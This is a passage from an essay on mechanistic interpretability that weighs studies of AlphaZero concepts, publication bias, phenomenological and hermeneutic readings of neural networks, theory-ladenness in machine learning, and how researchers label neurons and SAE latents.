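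| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept because it had few participants. Even if gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a gain about 5% of the time.

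One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called the concept's ideas useful but "not natural", and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four later.

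The grandmasters may have learned something more general than the intended concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply look harder for strange, patient moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely for top players because they look for such moves anyway.

A control group could have tested this by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers included that comparison when they taught networks, but not when they taught people. The networks learned more from the concept positions than from random ones, which supports the method. But they also got better at random positions, so even the networks learned something beyond the concept.

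It is also unclear what some of these concepts are. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in two puzzles for the same concept isn't obvious, and they warn that their descriptions may oversimplify it. AlphaZero may have a real concept for which we have no word, or a direction may combine several familiar ideas that happen to favour the same moves. The puzzle scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a player could learn either.

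A study of another network supports the broader idea that strong chess programs depart from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the stronger play.

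The study describes this as a paradox and concludes that the deeper representations become "alien". That may be right, but a drop in accuracy is weak evidence for it. The probes for black and white discs in Othello also did badly, and the missing concept turned out to be a familiar one, "mine" and "yours". The study also doesn't test whether people can learn whatever replaces the human concepts, so it doesn't replicate the grandmaster experiment.

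### Failed searches and hindsight

Researchers usually publish searches that find something remarkable but not ones that find nothing. Suppose fifty teams use the same method to look for unexpected representations and ten succeed. If only those ten publish, readers can't tell whether the method works one time in five or every time.

The interventions on the addition network and on Claude 3.5 Haiku are good evidence that those findings are not chance patterns. They don't help us estimate how often a similar search would succeed, because that depends on unreported searches. Someone who finds nothing unexpected in a new model needs that estimate before concluding that there was nothing to find.

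The published cases are also easier than average. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. For line breaking, a program can also label every example. Modular addition has an exact answer for every input, and in chess a much stronger player can supply the solutions. A network's representation of something like trustworthiness would have none of these advantages.

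Researchers also have to recognise a surprise before they can report it. Waves and helices were already familiar to the people who found them. Even in the chess study, where the concepts had no names, a candidate passed the filter only if a student network could learn it from examples. Some of the 97.6% that failed may have been meaningless, and others may have been real ideas that the student network could not learn or already had.

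Researchers usually describe their expectations in articles they write after they know the answer. The account of the failed probes for line breaking is unusually useful because it records specific wrong guesses. It would be better if researchers wrote down such guesses before they began searching, and also reported how many searches led nowhere. These records would help readers judge how surprising a finding was. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

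## Phenomenology and hermeneutics applied to neural networks

A researcher who writes down her guesses before a search is trying, like Husserl, to keep her assumptions apart from her findings. In *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) instead use his tradition to question whether it makes sense to say that a trained network represents things in the world.

### Symbols that nobody assigned

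Beckmann and colleagues criticise cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols that stand for external things. Its model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Whoever sets up such a machine decides what each symbol stands for. Nobody does this for the inside of a neural network, so a cognitivist has to suppose that the network acquired its own symbols during training. Beckmann and colleagues think that much of the field assumes this without argument, and that the assumption comes from a philosophical picture of the mind rather than any technical result.

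An engineer might reply that representations plainly exist, because she can reuse activations from a network trained on one task for another task. They answer that such an activation belongs to a single image, not to a general property, and that infinitely many other images could produce the same activation. In their view, the activation is a representation for the engineer who chose to use it.

This argument works only against a demanding notion of representation. An activation in Othello-GPT can carry information about who owns a disc, and affect the next move, without being a symbol that anyone assigned. Most interpretability claims require only this broader notion of representation. Beckmann and colleagues quote Francisco Varela, a critic of cognitivism, who called it "relatively uncontroversial".

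They also doubt that anyone will break networks down into operations on parts that each encode exactly one property of the input. The network that learned clock arithmetic shows that some networks can be broken down into intelligible steps. But that network did only one small task, and they may still be right about much of what large models do.

The preprint had the blunter title *Rejecting Cognitivism*. The published version treats computational phenomenology as one of several frameworks an engineer may choose from, depending on what she is studying.

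### Comparing a network with experience

Computational phenomenology compares trained networks with descriptions of experience. It sets aside questions about the brain, and about whether an external world exists, so that neither can dictate the comparison. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start from the world as we experience it.
2. Pick out one process, such as seeing which way up a scene is.
3. Compare it with the way a network handles a similar task.

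In an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, a person looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that familiar objects, especially faces, anchor this change. RotNet is a neural network trained to tell whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and maps of its activity show high values on faces. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network and the person have learned a similar trick.

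They also compare training to habit. Merleau-Ponty held that past experiences settle into habits, like sediment, instead of remaining as separate records. Training a network similarly adjusts the same weights repeatedly without storing each example separately.

Beckmann and colleagues draw on Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of imagination, in which he observed that we can picture the Pantheon without being able to count its columns. Images made by maximising a network's activation for some class are often indefinite in the same way. They take this as evidence against the idea that we imagine things by retrieving stored copies. This evidence is fairly weak, because a blurred copy would have no definite number of columns either.

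### Whose experience it is

Phenomenology describes experience from a first-person perspective, whereas an interpreter reads a network's activations from outside. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that RotNet experiences anything, and their method sets aside the question of machine consciousness. They also acknowledge that networks lack a body and a life shared with others. They are therefore comparing a person's account of her own experience with a picture that researchers made from activations.

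Someone still has to look at that picture and say that the bright patch is on a face. RotNet might be responding to hair above skin, or to two dark spots above a third. "Face" is the obvious word because faces matter so much in our own experience, where the comparison began. The method therefore relies on an assumption about meaning that an interpreter would want to check.

Experimenters could test whether RotNet relies on faces by turning only the faces in a photograph and seeing whether its answer changes. This would not show whether RotNet does so through habit or by using symbols, because an ordinary program with a stored rule that eyes go above mouths would also rely on faces, and that program would be an example of cognitivism.

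The interpreter's own experience is easier to study. She can notice that ten sentences seemed to share a theme and how quickly a word for it came to mind. These impressions are weak evidence about the network, and Colin and colleagues found that confidence is a poor predictor of accuracy. But her impressions influence which label she chooses, and the epoché could help her examine them.

### Whether machine learning can do without theory

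Suspending an assumption is different from having no assumptions. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that nobody can do science without theory, which here includes any background knowledge or concept of the thing under study. Some scientists and journalists hope that machine learning will remove the need for assumptions altogether and let people learn from data alone. Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal.

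Andrews argues that machine learning needs concepts or assumptions because it is a form of induction, drawing general conclusions from a limited number of examples. Since Hume, philosophers have recognised that examples alone never justify a general conclusion, and even counting two observations as the same kind of thing requires a concept. Andrews finds support in the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning algorithm generalises better than any other if every possible world is equally likely. An algorithm does well only when its built-in assumptions suit the world it is used in.

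Andrews then contrasts two cases. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, relies on biology throughout. Its designers gave it the sequences of related proteins and wrote a training objective that penalises impossible bonds. The other case is a popular way of mapping which genes are active in single cells. Researchers compress data with up to hundreds of thousands of dimensions into a flat plot and read the clusters as groups of cells. Some recommend the method because it needs little human input. In 2021, Chari and Pachter applied such a procedure to a known shape, and the plot hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

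The second case is a good warning for anyone who interprets clusters of activations, but comparing it with AlphaFold doesn't isolate the effect of theory. AlphaFold also had known protein structures to learn from, while the cell maps had no correct answers to check against, which could explain much of the difference.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, criticise an earlier version of Andrews's argument, along with several similar ones. They consider only domain knowledge, such as knowledge of medicine or economics, and they distinguish building a model from using it. A modeller has to know how infections spread to write down the standard equations for an epidemic. But an engineer whose network detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without any theory about knees. She needs only new images and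 perhaps a few changed settings. They call such model-building "theory-indifferent".

Medical knowledge still influences the model, because somebody selected and labelled the scans. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection" and treat it as separate from building the model. They also agree that scientists need domain knowledge to use the result. Andrews counts choosing the problem and preparing the data as part of model-building, so much of the dispute is about where model-building begins. Termine and colleagues are right that the engineer doesn't need a theory of knees, but she does need some assumptions. When she uses a network designed for images, she is already assuming that neighbouring pixels are related.

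Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) illustrate both points. Researchers have trained the same designs on networks for chess, Othello and language, and nothing in those designs refers to chess pieces or parts of speech. Researchers who use them still assume that features are sparse and lie along directions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that anyone who chooses a TopK SAE assumes that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. Researchers use their knowledge of chess later, when they describe a latent as "white knight on f3".

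### Assuming that people can understand the answer

Interpretability also depends on an assumption about its readers. In the same paper, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If $C_M$ is the set of concepts a network uses and $C_H$ the set people already understand, the difficult ones are in

$$C_M \setminus C_H$$

People could learn some of these concepts, as the grandmasters apparently did with AlphaZero's. Others might be "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to us. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to intelligences within a certain "explanatory complexity class".

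The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run another computer's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above a certain level can likewise follow another mind's explanations, given enough time, notes and tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave the complexity class undefined, and until someone defines it, a defender can excuse any failure by saying that the network was outside the class. "Most" also needs a measure. They suggest the share of variance explained, but the J-space showed that a small share of the variance can strongly influence what a model reports. Even if the weak form is true, the few concepts we can't understand might be the ones that make a model dangerous.

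The principle is easier to defend as a working assumption, like Gadamer's advice to presume that a text makes sense. A researcher who expects a latent to be intelligible will keep looking after her first label fails. She goes wrong only if she treats this expectation as evidence that a plausible label is correct.

### Human concepts and single neurons

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) separates the claim that networks learn human concepts from the claim that they store each concept in a single unit, such as a neuron or channel. Researchers often conflate the two. He thinks the evidence is mixed for the first claim and weak for the second.

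Some evidence suggests that neural networks learn human concepts. Engineers can retrain an image network for a new task with little data, which would be hard if it had learned only quirks of the old dataset. Other tests suggest that image classifiers use colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But adding noise too faint for a person to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, and work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicates that networks use patterns that reliably predict the right answer but that people don't use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that more of the useful concepts are non-human.

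For the claim about units, he proposes that a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or alters the concept's effect on the network's predictions. He then examines the scores used in Network Dissection, which divide the overlap between a unit's active area and the area marked for a concept by the total area the two cover. A unit needs a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Even the best examples in the original paper scored only about 0.3, and one network had up to 37 "airplane" units.

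In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the class they affected by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but that doesn't follow, because the units may substitute for one another. The threshold of 0.04 is a much stronger reason for doubt.

His evidence is about units, mostly in image classifiers, so it leaves open whether directions or SAE latents do better. His two conditions also apply to those. The latent for words starting with S met the first condition for most such words but failed it for "short".

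### Holding back the name

An interpreter of activations would have to adapt the epoché to suspend her belief about what a component means rather than her belief in an external world.

A researcher could start by waiting to name a neuron. For neuron 221 in BERT, she could write "these ten questions about songs activate the neuron more than the other Quora questions", which describes only what she has seen. "The neuron detects songs" claims more, and tests on other datasets proved it wrong. Referring to thousands of components only by number would be unworkable, but a provisional label could at least include the dataset it is based on, as in "songs, Quora only".

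The epoché also requires a researcher to keep the suspended belief in view. If she expects to find a latent for deception, she should write that down, along with what would change her mind, instead of trying to look at the examples without expectations. Heidegger warned that a meaning the reader has assumed can seem to be right there in the text. Blinding guards against this more reliably than willpower. The annotators of BERT's strongest examples didn't know which came from neurons and which from random directions, so they couldn't favour neurons, but they could still favour topics that are easy to name.

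Husserl's imaginative variation also has a counterpart. Anna can take a sentence that activates a latent, change one thing at a time, and see when the activation disappears. When she imagined different kinds of letter, she judged each case by her own idea of a letter. Here she can judge by the network's activation, which is an improvement, although she still tries only the changes she can think of.

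### Revising the units as well as the labels

An interpreter who applies the hermeneutic circle to a dictionary of latents can respond in several ways when a label fails. Suppose a latent labeled "animal" does not activate on dogs. She could change the label to "animals other than dogs", which is the easiest repair but the one that most obscures how this latent relates to the others. She could also change the unit by treating this latent and the one for dogs as a single detector. Or she could change her view of the whole dictionary, and suspect that other general latents have gaps wherever a specific latent exists.

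In the study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single curve replaced separate latents as the unit of analysis. Interpreting Othello-GPT required changing the label from "black" to "mine".

Some interpretive circles are vicious. If a researcher picks one of two dictionaries because its latents are more understandable, she can't then cite it as evidence that networks use understandable features. She would need to pick it on other grounds, or test it on something she didn't use to choose it.

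An interpreter who is free to change both labels and units can approach a perfect fit without learning anything, as with the unrestricted translations that Sutter and colleagues tested. Betti's complaint about Gadamer was similar, since a coherent reading can still be incorrect. New data and interventions have to limit the revisions.

Paul meant something by his letter, but a latent may mean nothing, so presuming that it has a meaning is riskier. Unlike Anna, though, the interpreter can alter the latent as often as she likes and observe what the network does next.

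### Whether this is only hypothesis testing

A sceptic could say that all of this is ordinary scientific practice under grander names. Scientists already record predictions, blind their observers, vary one thing at a time and revise theories that fail. Sharkey and colleagues describe a cycle of testing and revision for reverse engineering, which is the hermeneutic circle without the name. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption with artificial data and a probe, and their work can be repeated without any knowledge of Husserl.

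The sceptic is right about procedures. One could object that hypothesis testing starts too late, after someone has already chosen the units and the vocabulary. When the hypothesis that latent 12 detects animals fails, we can't tell from the result whether the label, the latent or the whole dictionary is at fault. But philosophers of science made this point about experiments in general long ago, without appealing to Heidegger.

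*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues more broadly that philosophy can clarify the field's concepts and methods. The best support for this claim comes from distinctions that change what a result means, such as the distinction between information a representation carries and information the network uses, or between an object, a property and a relation. Neither distinction depends on phenomenology or hermeneutics, whose contribution is more modest. They give reasons to expect that people will mistake their assumptions for observations, and that a label may be wrong even if it makes sense of every example.

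An experiment could test whether such reminders help by giving two groups of researchers the same latents. One group would name them immediately, while the other would first record its expectations, describe the examples and test variations. Both sets of labels could be scored for purity and coverage on texts that neither group had seen. If the second group's labels scored no better, there would be little practical reason to delay naming.
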